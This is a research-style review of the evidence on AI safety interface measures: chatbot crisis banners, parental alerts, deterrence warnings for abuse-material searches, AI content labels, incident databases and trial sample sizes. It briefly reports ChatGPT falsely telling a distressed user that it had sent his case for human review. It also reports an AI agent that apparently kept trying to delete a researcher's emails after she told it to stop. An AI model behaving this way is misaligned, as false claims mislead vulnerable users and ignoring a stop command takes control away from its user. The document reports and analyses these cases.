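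Four in 14 is not a reliable estimate of how often the banner fails in ordinary use, because several descriptions were of the same patient with and without test results, and each prompt made the system choose one of four levels of urgency. Medical Brief reports that OpenAI also objected that the test didn't reflect typical use of the product and that the company keeps updating the model. Still, a patient could easily mention normal blood tests, and OpenAI had already acknowledged a similar problem. Its *Helping people when they need it most* says that its software sometimes failed to block content because it underestimated how serious the content was.

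Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the software with written cases, so they couldn't observe whether people call the crisis line after seeing the banner.

### Alerts to parents

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. A teenager in crisis may not seek help, and an alert gives a parent the chance to step in.

Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent account, to find out what triggers an alert. Posing as teenagers, they spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations of up to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

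The testers ran hundreds of prompts on the accounts over several weeks and received four alerts. Two came before the launch of the teen version, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was immediate.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. Four alerts are too few to establish this. OpenAI offered another explanation, that alerts can't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the new accounts had passed that point and others hadn't. Under either explanation, a parent who links accounts one evening because they are worried may wrongly believe the alerts are already working.

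An alert can also go to the wrong person. One character the testers played was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and alerting him to her messages could have made her situation worse.

Many teenagers would never get these protections. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussing middle school and even saying they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the teen version never switched on. This also matters for SB 243, whose reminders for minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor.

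### Changing what the model says

Reminders, banners and alerts do not change what the chatbot says. A crisis number does little good if the reply beside it encourages a delusion. Changing the model to give better replies can help even users who ignore every banner, much as automatic emergency braking can help a driver who ignores an alert.

The table gives OpenAI's main figures on such changes, which it published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) after working with more than 170 clinicians. The figures for real use compare an updated GPT-5 with the August version, while the clinicians compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

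| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% |

These shares are small, but ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent has stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people show them each week. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change.

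The falls are in replies graded as undesired, meaning that they didn't fully comply with OpenAI's own description of how the model should behave. The company used the same kind of description to train the model. Clinicians are a more independent check, though they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their judgements. OpenAI doesn't report whether fewer users harmed themselves, or whether more sought help or recovered. Safer replies could plausibly lead to all three, but the company also expanded access to hotlines and added break reminders around the same time, so it would be hard to credit any improvement among users to the replies alone.

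Later tests suggest that replies can improve in one way and get worse in another. Psychiatrists advising Common Sense Media identified 201 prompts that should lead a chatbot to suggest a source of help. The table compares ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts before and after the teen version launched.

| The reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
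| Any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Between the two rounds of testing, the share of replies that included a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. The clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. A teenager with depression who isn't in immediate danger may gain more from talking to a parent than from a hotline number, but talking to a parent is a poor substitute for a hotline when someone needs help within minutes. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences.

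The problem extends beyond teenagers and OpenAI. *Large language models for late-life depression* graded chatbots' replies to questions about depression in older people. When a crisis response was needed, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 replies, Google's Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four.

### Should companies and lawmakers wait for proof?

There is a good case for showing crisis banners before trials have established whether they prevent suicides. A banner is easy to display and might prevent a death. Because suicide is rare, a trial large enough to detect a difference could take years. Few people would want a company to wait for the results before giving a crisis number to someone who has just written that they plan to kill themselves.

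That argument is weaker for measures that can harm the user. A needless banner wastes only a few seconds, but alerting a parent unnecessarily can damage a teenager's trust or endanger them. Reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human does little for adults who already know, and might distress the isolated people it is supposed to protect.

Warning fatigue grows with every false alarm. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger, and software shows a banner to 80% of them and, by mistake, to 1% of everyone else. It would show the banner to 1,200 people in danger and 9,985 people who aren't, so only about one banner in nine would go to someone who needs it. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of the 30 called for one. A teenager who has seen many such referrals may stop reading them. Making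 the software in the example less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more than the 300 people in danger it already misses.

A safeguard can also make people less careful by giving them false reassurance. A parent who has set up alerts may stop asking how their child is and assume that all is well when no alert arrives. Sometimes the chatbot itself gives the false reassurance. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed one man's conversations with ChatGPT during weeks of delusion and found that, when he was distressed, ChatGPT told him it had marked his case for human review, which it had no ability to do.

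Lawmakers can act before there is proof that the banners help and still require companies to collect better evidence than SB 243's referral counts. For example, clinicians could review a random sample of conversations in which no banner appeared, including extra conversations that mention distress, to estimate how many people in danger the software missed. Finding out whether the banners help would also require following up with users who agreed to take part.

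## Do labels, warnings and added steps deter deliberate misuse?

Crisis banners and driver alerts are meant to protect people who don't want to get hurt. A fraudster, or someone looking for images of child abuse, wants what the safeguard is meant to prevent, and the harm is to someone else.

Most interaction guidelines assume that the user and the designer both want the system to work well, so they say little about deliberate misuse. Another likely reason is that companies divide the work between teams. According to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), "trust and safety" teams typically help write warnings about illegal material, whereas the Microsoft, Google and Apple guidelines address product designers. A company whose guidelines ignore abuse may therefore still be working hard to prevent it.

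Interface design could reduce deliberate misuse by deterring offenders with warnings or extra steps, or by alerting targets, for example with a label on a fake video. The best field evidence on deterrence comes from warnings shown to people who search for child sexual abuse material, mostly on ordinary websites and search engines.

### Decoy websites

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues ran two randomised trials on GetFit, a working fitness website they had built and advertised to young Australian men. The website carried fake advertisements for pornography sites. When a visitor clicked on one, the software randomly sent him straight to the fake site's entrance page or showed him a full-screen warning first. The researchers then recorded whether he tried to enter.

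*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022) reports the first trial, which had 419 participants and advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse material. In the second trial, which had 528 participants, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised free pornography for anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman (*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 2022).

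| Trial | Warning | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 73% |
| First | Police may trace users, or viewing may be illegal in some countries | About 50% |
| Second | None | 60% |
| Second | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 43% |
| Second | Same text, with a cartoon of a man being arrested for it | 38% |

These are large effects for a sentence or two of text. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers. The cartoon may have added nothing, since chance could easily explain a five-point gap between groups of this size.

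The wording may not explain all of the effect, because people who saw a warning also had to get past an extra screen, and some might have given up even if it had been blank. The first trial offers some evidence that the wording mattered, because it also tested warnings that the material could harm the viewer or the performers, and these had smaller effects that could be due to chance (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*).

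CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of crime-prevention programmes, rates these warnings "Effective" for reducing access to child abuse material. That is more than the two trials showed. For legal and ethical reasons, neither trial offered any such material. Both measured only a single click, so a man who turned back at the decoy site could have gone to a real pornography site a minute later.

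### A chatbot on Pornhub

From February 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to UK visitors who searched for terms associated with child abuse. The message referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity. In March 2022 Pornhub added reThink, a simple chatbot with prewritten replies that offered the same help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happened up to August 2023.

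In July 2021, when visitors saw only the warning, 10.1 in every 10,000 searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, the figure was 8.0. In July 2023, when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about four weeks, it was 8.8. This suggests that the chatbot deterred some searches, but Pornhub had also reworded the warning twice in the two months before the switch-off. There was no randomised comparison group, so other changes to the site or its audience could also explain the difference. The evaluators had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure the effect of having a warning at all.

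Of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning, 82% had only one. *Trigger for change*, the charity's own report (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), treats this as evidence that one warning was enough to make people stop at that moment. Some surely did stop, but others would have searched only once anyway, because they had typed an ambiguous term or because the search returned nothing they wanted. The figure also counts sessions rather than people. Pornhub identified a session by a cookie stored in the browser, so a man who searched once in each of five private windows could appear in the data as five sessions with one warning each, even though he had kept searching.

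Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one for every 5,700 appearances. The charity also traced 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, to the warning or the chatbot. Some of these people wanted counselling. Others were terrified that the police were coming because of a single search, and a few wanted technical help removing the warning from their screen.

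### Google and the dark web

Since 2013, Google has warned people who search for abuse material. In February 2025 it replaced a message that was mostly about reporting illegal images with one that stressed the consequences of looking for them and offered confidential help. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, compared how much the rate of repeat searches changed in nine countries that received the new message and in five similar countries where Google showed no message. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, can isolate the effect of the new message if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

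After the change, the share of sessions with another such search was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The researchers had only three weeks of data from before the change to check the trends. In a second comparison, limited to European countries, the drop was 5.6 points. They abandoned a third comparison because the trends had already diverged. News stories also affected the data. When police in Denmark arrested a former politician over abuse images, curious Danes probably made one-off searches that looked like those of people deterred by a warning.

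Umbach and colleagues measured the benefit of a better warning over an older one, so the total effect of warning people could be larger. But they could follow users only within one session on Google, so they couldn't tell someone who gave up from someone who closed Google and opened Tor, the browser that gives access to the anonymous "dark web".

Ó Ciardha and colleagues studied people who were already searching the dark web. The dark web search engine Ahmia blocks searches for child abuse material and shows a page with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in 2025, it rotated a neutral message and eight others about the law, harm to children, self-control or distress. On every tenth day, it chose a message at random for each search. All eight drew more clicks on the link than the neutral message did. The most successful was a blunt statement that searching for and viewing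 such images adds to the harm children suffer. Across the site, the share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.7% before the trial to 15.7% during it, though a simpler page layout probably accounted for some of the increase.

The share of searches that triggered a warning did not change detectably. The estimate was 8% lower odds, but the confidence interval runs from 25% lower to 13% higher, so a modest reduction is possible. The messages clearly led more people to look at a source of help. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so it is unknown whether fewer people went on searching. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for such material. Three quarters of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The figure doesn't separate people who changed their behaviour from those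 who only reflected on it, which is much easier.

### Warnings inside generative AI products

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's partners displayed its warnings about 70 million times in 2024 and 2025. Q Radio's *More than 70 million warnings sent* lists ChatGPT among the services that show them. The charity describes all 70 million as intercepted attempts to cause harm. About 1% led to a click for help, and the charity believes that most of the other users were interrupted. But the total would be the same if those users had read the warning and carried on. Smith and colleagues report that the click rate on the most widely seen warning, on the file-storage service Mega, has fallen over time, perhaps because people have got used to it.

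No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a warning deters users of a generative AI product. The charity plans to work with partners in the AI and pornography industries to compare versions of the warning, but its May 2026 report gives no results. *Think Twice Before You Search* proposes deterrence messages for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, and describes this use of search as under-studied.

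The search-engine results may not apply to chatbots. A search takes a second and is often done on impulse or out of curiosity, while someone making a fake image of a classmate has to find a picture and describe what they want. That gives them more time to reconsider, but those who get as far as the prompt may also be more committed. Chatbots also usually refuse such requests, so a warning would matter only if it stopped people from trying again. Some do try again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that, in chatbot logs of people asking for stories, 17% of the prompts that followed a refused sensitive request repeated an earlier one, compared with 8% after an answered request.

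### Why fewer attempts may not mean much less harm

Warnings work best on people who are unsure. Someone who clicked out of curiosity, or who hadn't realised that the act was a crime, may stop, while a committed offender already knows the law and has decided to break it. The people who continue after a warning are therefore more determined, on average, than everyone who saw it. If they also do more harm per person, the warning will reduce attempts by a larger percentage than it reduces harm.

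In this invented example, 1,000 people try to misuse a service, and most of the harm comes from a tenth of them.

| Group | People | Harmful acts each | Share the warning stops | Acts without warning | Acts with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 900 | 1 | 50% | 900 | 450 |
| Determined | 100 | 20 | 5% | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **46%** | **2,900** | **2,350** |

The warning stops 46% of the people but prevents only 19% of the harm. If a third of the hesitant people who stopped did the same thing on another site, the warning would prevent only 14% of the harm. The number of people misusing the company's own site would still fall by almost half.

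The Pornhub data fit this account. The share of searches that triggered a warning was slightly lower towards the end of a session than at the start, but only in sessions with seven or fewer warnings. The evaluators grouped sessions by the number of warnings, which weakens this evidence, because the group with eight or more consists by definition of people who kept searching.

Warnings can still be useful despite selection. Preventing 550 harmful acts with a line of text would be well worth the effort, and some hesitant people would have become determined if nothing had interrupted them. Umbach and colleagues suggest that a warning on an ordinary search engine may keep people from ever moving to the dark web. If so, the benefit would appear years later and in places where Google has no data.

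Stopping determined users, however, depends mainly on restricting the model and access to it, because a warning leaves the decision with the offender. A model that can't or won't produce an image stops both curious and determined users, at least until someone finds a way around it, and closing an account forces the offender to start again. Google, Pornhub and Ahmia all block or filter results as well as displaying a message. For AI services, *Prevention in Generative AI Services*, by NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, recommends software that blocks both exploitative prompts and exploitative output. These restrictions also fail, because people can download an open model, run it on their own computer and retrain it to make abusive images, as Skeadas (2026) notes in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse*. A warning is even easier to remove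 from such a model, since the user controls the whole interface.

### Labels for the people on the receiving end

Some fakes will get past every restriction, so alerting the people who see them is also worthwhile. The most ambitious legal attempt to do this is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required disclosure for chatbots, machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*, it also covers systems that read people's emotions or categorise them by physical traits. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the duties don't depend on how risky the system is.

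A criminal who uses a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner won't label it as a clone, so the duty to label deepfakes mainly affects people who were not trying to deceive anyone. Machine-readable marks are more promising because the tool adds them without the user's cooperation. But the criminal can choose a tool that doesn't add them, and a mark protects listeners only if the app that plays the recording checks for it and tells them.

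Labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, even when people believe the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people messages about public policies with a label naming an AI or a human as the author, or with no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

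Other researchers have found that labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human, particularly a human expert. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate an AI's argument as unconvincing and still move towards its conclusion, and that shift matters more for limiting manipulation.

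It is also reasonable to ignore a label on a policy argument, because coming from a machine doesn't make a good argument worse. But if a caller claims to be someone's daughter, learning that a computer generated the voice ought to end the conversation. Experiments on policy messages may therefore underestimate how much a label would help against impersonation fraud, provided it reached the victim in time.

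Labelling a fake video may undo only part of its harm. People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after they accept that it was false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. A viewer who has watched a politician apparently take a bribe may still think less of that politician after learning that the video was fake. A warning before the video might work better than a correction afterwards, but it can't be relied on to cancel the video's effect.

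Labels can also damage trust in content that is true. The same survey describes research in which an AI wrote highly effective pro-vaccination messages, but people liked them less when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a health authority. Labelling AI-written leaflets could therefore cost an honest health agency its readers' confidence without affecting someone who spreads vaccine rumours unlabelled. Unlabelled fakes might even benefit, because research on fact-checking has found that putting warnings on some false headlines makes readers more willing to believe false headlines without warnings. If AI labels have the same effect, unlabelled fakes will look more genuine as honest publishers label their content more consistently.

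## What can incident records show?

Most of the trials described so far were too small to count deaths or serious injuries, so researchers measured clicks, glances and ignored alerts. Incident records document harm directly, and volunteers and government agencies have collected thousands of reports of crashes, injuries and frauds that involve AI. The descriptions of individual events are much more useful than the totals. If companies adopt a guideline and it works, the number of incidents should fall, but the totals depend on so many other things that they are nearly useless for measuring the guideline's effect.

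### How an event gets into the records

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Booth (2026), in TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so an event usually has to reach the press before it can become an entry. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1618. Atherton's two earlier roundups list 109 and 108 for the preceding three-month periods. The cybersecurity firm RockCyber cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report, which counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

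Some of this growth comes from the editors' own searches. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After reports of fake election videos there, Atherton searched local news for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The editors also keep adding old events, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that figures for past years may change.

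The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger and more automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news stories about AI into "incidents", which caused actual harm, "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated events. By mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AIM* listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The hazards include a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI. Two separate entries dated 12 September 2026 are about the heads of AI companies wanting to slow AI development. Nobody was hurt in these examples, and no interface could have prevented them.

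Two American schemes rely on legally required reports instead of press coverage. One is MAUDE, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report when they suspect that a medical device contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Patients and clinicians may also send reports.

The other scheme covers automated vehicles. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. For partial driving automation, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* limits this to crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The reporting rules for self-driving vehicles are stricter.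 NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on partial automation and 5,400 on self-driving vehicles, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

### Why more incidents can mean less danger

None of these totals accounts for how much people use the products. In a hypothetical case, reported incidents could rise from 100 to 150 while use of a product doubles and people become more likely to report incidents.

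| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 150 | Up 50% |
| Uses of the product | 1 million | 2 million | Doubled |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 100 | 75 | Down 25% |
| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 10% | 20% | Doubled |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 750 | Down 25% |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 1,000 | 375 | Down 62.5% |

In this example, the product has become much safer even though reported incidents rose by 50%, from 100 to 150. But if the share of incidents that people report had fallen from 20% to 10%, the same reports would mean that the actual number had risen from 500 to 1,500 and the rate per million uses had gone up by half.

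Media coverage of AI incidents changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the news, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A chatbot suicide that would have been a lead story in 2024 might get only a paragraph once there have been many lawsuits. Reporting also depends on equipment. NHTSA points out that a carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, simply because it hears about more of them.

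Following a guideline can increase reporting. Microsoft's guidelines tell designers to invite feedback, and a company that adds a prominent "report a problem" button will probably hear of more problems. If some of these reach a public database, following the guideline will make the company look worse.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share adjusts for growing interest in AI, but the amount of news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. Coverage of product launches, for example, would lower the share even if AI use were no safer.

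The organizations that collect incident reports also change their rules. The OECD switched to its present method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries. NHTSA narrowed its reporting requirements in June 2025, for example by dropping some minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car. A company that had redesigned its warnings that month might have reported fewer crashes afterward even if the new warnings had no effect.

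### What was on the screen, and who came to no harm?

Even a perfect count of incidents couldn't show whether a guideline helped unless we also knew which design people were using. A news story about a man who lost his savings to a voice-cloning scam will report how much he lost, but seldom whether his phone displayed a warning, what the warning said, and whether he saw it. The basic facts can also be uncertain. The AI Incident Database's entry for a fatal crash into a Texas home cites the driver's reported statement that driver assistance was on. This appears to be the Tesla crash mentioned earlier, in which the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

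Incident records also leave out the people for whom nothing went wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 reported accidents involved products with a warning, but that these products accounted for 95% of all use. Products without the warning then had ten accidents in the other 5% of use, more than twice the rate of products with it. The accident reports alone would make the warning look worthless, because they don't show how much each kind of product was used. Even with usage data, confounding could distort the comparison.

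Cases in which a warning worked are the hardest to find in incident records. When NHTSA renewed its crash-reporting order in 2026, it declined to require reports of near misses and successful interventions by the automation because of the extra work for companies.

### Device faults and problems of use

Medical-device reports contain more detail than most press stories. Lyell and colleagues (2023) read 266 reports to MAUDE from 2015 to October 2021 about 25 devices that used machine learning. They separated problems with a device, including its input data, from problems with how people used it.

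| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| How someone used it | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Problems of use were rare but about four times as likely as other problems to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This may be a strong argument for better interaction design, but reporting rules could account for much of the difference. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that might have injured someone even if it didn't. Harmless user mistakes are less likely to trigger that duty or to come to the manufacturer's attention. If these mistakes are missing from the database, problems of use will look more dangerous than they are.

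The "device" category is also a poor measure of AI errors. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly about mechanical failures such as an arm that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm's error. More than half of the harms were extra doses of X-rays, typically because staff had to repeat a failed scan. Manufacturers, who have an interest in blaming the user, submitted 241 of the reports.

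The individual cases are more informative. Five people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The device could detect irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, a limit disclosed in its labelling. One man with a completely blocked artery said he delayed going to hospital because the device "said nothing was wrong". The manufacturer classed these events as user error, but a frightened person with chest pain is unlikely to remember the labelling, and "normal" is easy to misunderstand. Users needed to see the device's limits alongside the result.

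Another report described someone planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop during the Covid-19 pandemic. An accidental click moved the target area, and the reviewer approved the plan without noticing the change. The first treatment went to the wrong place, though the report mentioned no injury. The manufacturer of a radiotherapy planning device wrote in two of its reports that it would consider making the product easier to use, but many other reports recorded only that the device had worked as designed.

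### What the device reports leave out

Cohen (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, assessed reports on about 950 AI devices in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, and judged the reporting system insufficient to establish whether the devices are safe. MAUDE indicates severity only through broad labels such as "malfunction" or "injury", and it's often unclear whether the AI was involved in the event. The labels can also be misleading. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, 231 of them classed as malfunctions, but many of these attributed the problem to user error, such as using expired test strips.

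That example also shows that two careful teams can count different things in the same database, depending on what they consider an AI device. Lyell and colleagues left out the glucose meters they came across because they found no evidence in the approval documents that the meters used machine learning.

Most AI-enabled medical devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), all involving just 36 devices, about one in 20 of those it examined. The other devices may be safe, hospitals may rarely use them, or nobody may have reported their failures. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) lists reasons staff don't report problems with medical devices: they don't connect the harm with the device, don't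 know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon.

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, found no estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare that divides the number of incidents by the amount of use. Recalls are easier to count. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) linked both use-related problems and insufficient information in reports to a higher risk of recall. This supports the view that use-related problems matter, though recalls also depend on how closely manufacturers and regulators monitor the devices.

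### What the records are good for

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The heart-monitor reports prove that people can mistake a "normal" result from a narrow test for proof that they are healthy, so advice to make clear what a system can do addresses a real danger. The AI Incident Database has an entry about an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails even though she told it to stop. That entry can't show how often agents ignore such commands, but it gives designers a good reason to test whether users can stop an agent.

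Researchers can also use incident reports to decide what to test. A designer who reads the heart-monitor reports might put "this device cannot detect a heart attack" beside every result. An experiment could then test whether the warning changes how many people say they would call an ambulance in a written scenario where they have chest pain. NHTSA says that crash reports on partial automation have informed numerous investigations, and that it uses the data to judge whether carmakers design adequately for foreseeable misuse. It counts the automation as "engaged" even if the driver tried to turn it on and the car rejected the attempt, so the reports can include crashes in which the driver wrongly believed the car was steering.

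With enough cases, researchers can sort failures into types and look for types that the guidelines neglect. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* used language models to classify entries in the AI Incident Database and tagged 51% of them as intentional. Atherton's largest group for May to July 2026 was scams and impersonation, with 27 of the 148 incidents. Press coverage probably exaggerates these shares, since reporters are more likely to cover a deepfake of a president than a clerk who trusted a wrong answer. But deliberate misuse is clearly common, and the company guidelines barely mention it.

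### What a report would have to contain

To test a guideline, researchers would need to know which design the user had, what it displayed, what the user then did, and how many people used the same design without an incident. The US crash-reporting order, which NHTSA last amended in 2025, covers only some of this information.

| Information needed | Why it matters | What the US order provides |
|---|---|---|
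| Version of the interface | Separates users of the old and new designs | The version of the automation, which the company may ask to keep confidential |
| Warnings shown, with their timing | Shows whether the measure operated at all | No separate item in NHTSA's outline of the public data; a company may describe warnings in its narrative |
| What the user did | Separates an ignored warning from one that came too late | Whether the automation was on and how the vehicle was moving, but no separate item for the driver's response in that outline |
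| Exposure for each version | Turns a count into a rate | Not required |

The version is the most promising item. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items, but two of them are the version and the narrative, where an outsider would look for information about the design. Even a disclosed version number is useful only if the company publishes what changed between versions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the fields on the previous form, including the odometer reading. That reading gives the total distance driven by a car that crashed, but not the distance it drove with the automation on, or anything about the cars that didn't crash.

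Several groups commented on the order in 2026, and NHTSA considered adding fleet mileage. It declined because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and because it can request mileage during an investigation, as it did after learning of 20 crashes in Teslas with the Autopilot update. This is a reasonable way to find defects, but without mileage the public can't turn crash counts into rates. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to add mileage.

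Other schemes will provide less of the data needed to test the guidelines. California's counts of crisis referrals from chatbots, for example, won't include what users did next. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly under a common reporting framework. That should bring in cases the press missed, but the people submitting them can't know how many others used the same product safely, because only the company has that figure.

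If incident reports had to list every warning displayed, companies would have a reason to display more of them, because manufacturers already cite labelling when they attribute an accident to the user. A useful report would therefore also state how many similar warnings the user had seen in the previous month and how many were false alarms.

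## What study would settle the question?

In the most direct test, researchers would give everyone the same AI system, randomly assign each person either an interface that follows a guideline or an ordinary one, and count the deaths, injuries or frauds in each group. Nobody appears to have done this with enough people to detect a realistic effect on harm.

### How many people a trial needs

The number depends on how common the harm is and how much of it the measure prevents. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

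n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people or sessions in each group, p₁ is the share that end in harm without the measure, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 limits the false-positive risk to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results would vary by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting an effect half as large requires a sample roughly four times as large.

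If 1 in 10,000 chatbot sessions leads to serious harm and a new warning would prevent a fifth of these harms, then p₁ is 0.01%, p₂ is 0.008%, and each group needs about 3.5 million sessions. For treatment failure in a clinic, where p₁ might be 2.0% and p₂ 1.6%, each group needs about 17,300 patients. The table adds other effect sizes and a proxy outcome for comparison.

| Outcome without the measure | Needed per group to detect a 50% reduction | 20% reduction | 10% reduction |
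|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm in 1 of 10,000 sessions | 470,000 | 3.5 million | 14.9 million |
| Treatment failure in 2% of patients | 2,300 | 17,300 | 73,100 |
| Unresolved alert in 40% of visits | 80 | 560 | 2,300 |

The last row explains why researchers so often settle for proxies. A single clinic could run that study in a few weeks.

For rare harms, a study's ability to detect a difference depends on the number of events. In both of the 20% examples, the study would record about 350 harms in one group and 280 in the other. When NHTSA began re-examining Tesla's Autopilot recall, it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars.

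The clinic figure is also too low, because it treats every patient as independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 94 patients of one clinician provide less information than 94 patients who each have a different clinician. To correct for this, researchers multiply the sample size by a *design effect* of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per clinician and r is the correlation between their results. With 94 patients per clinician, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.93. Each group then needs about 33,400 patients, or almost 67,000 in all, compared with the 9,691 enrolled in the Kenyan trial.

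If such a trial ran long enough for each clinician to see 188 patients instead of 94, it would still need about 264 clinicians per group, down from 356. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to detect differences in deaths and hospital stays, but decided against it because of the resources required.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter false-positive risk of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that level, the chatbot example would need about 6 million sessions per group instead of 3.5 million.

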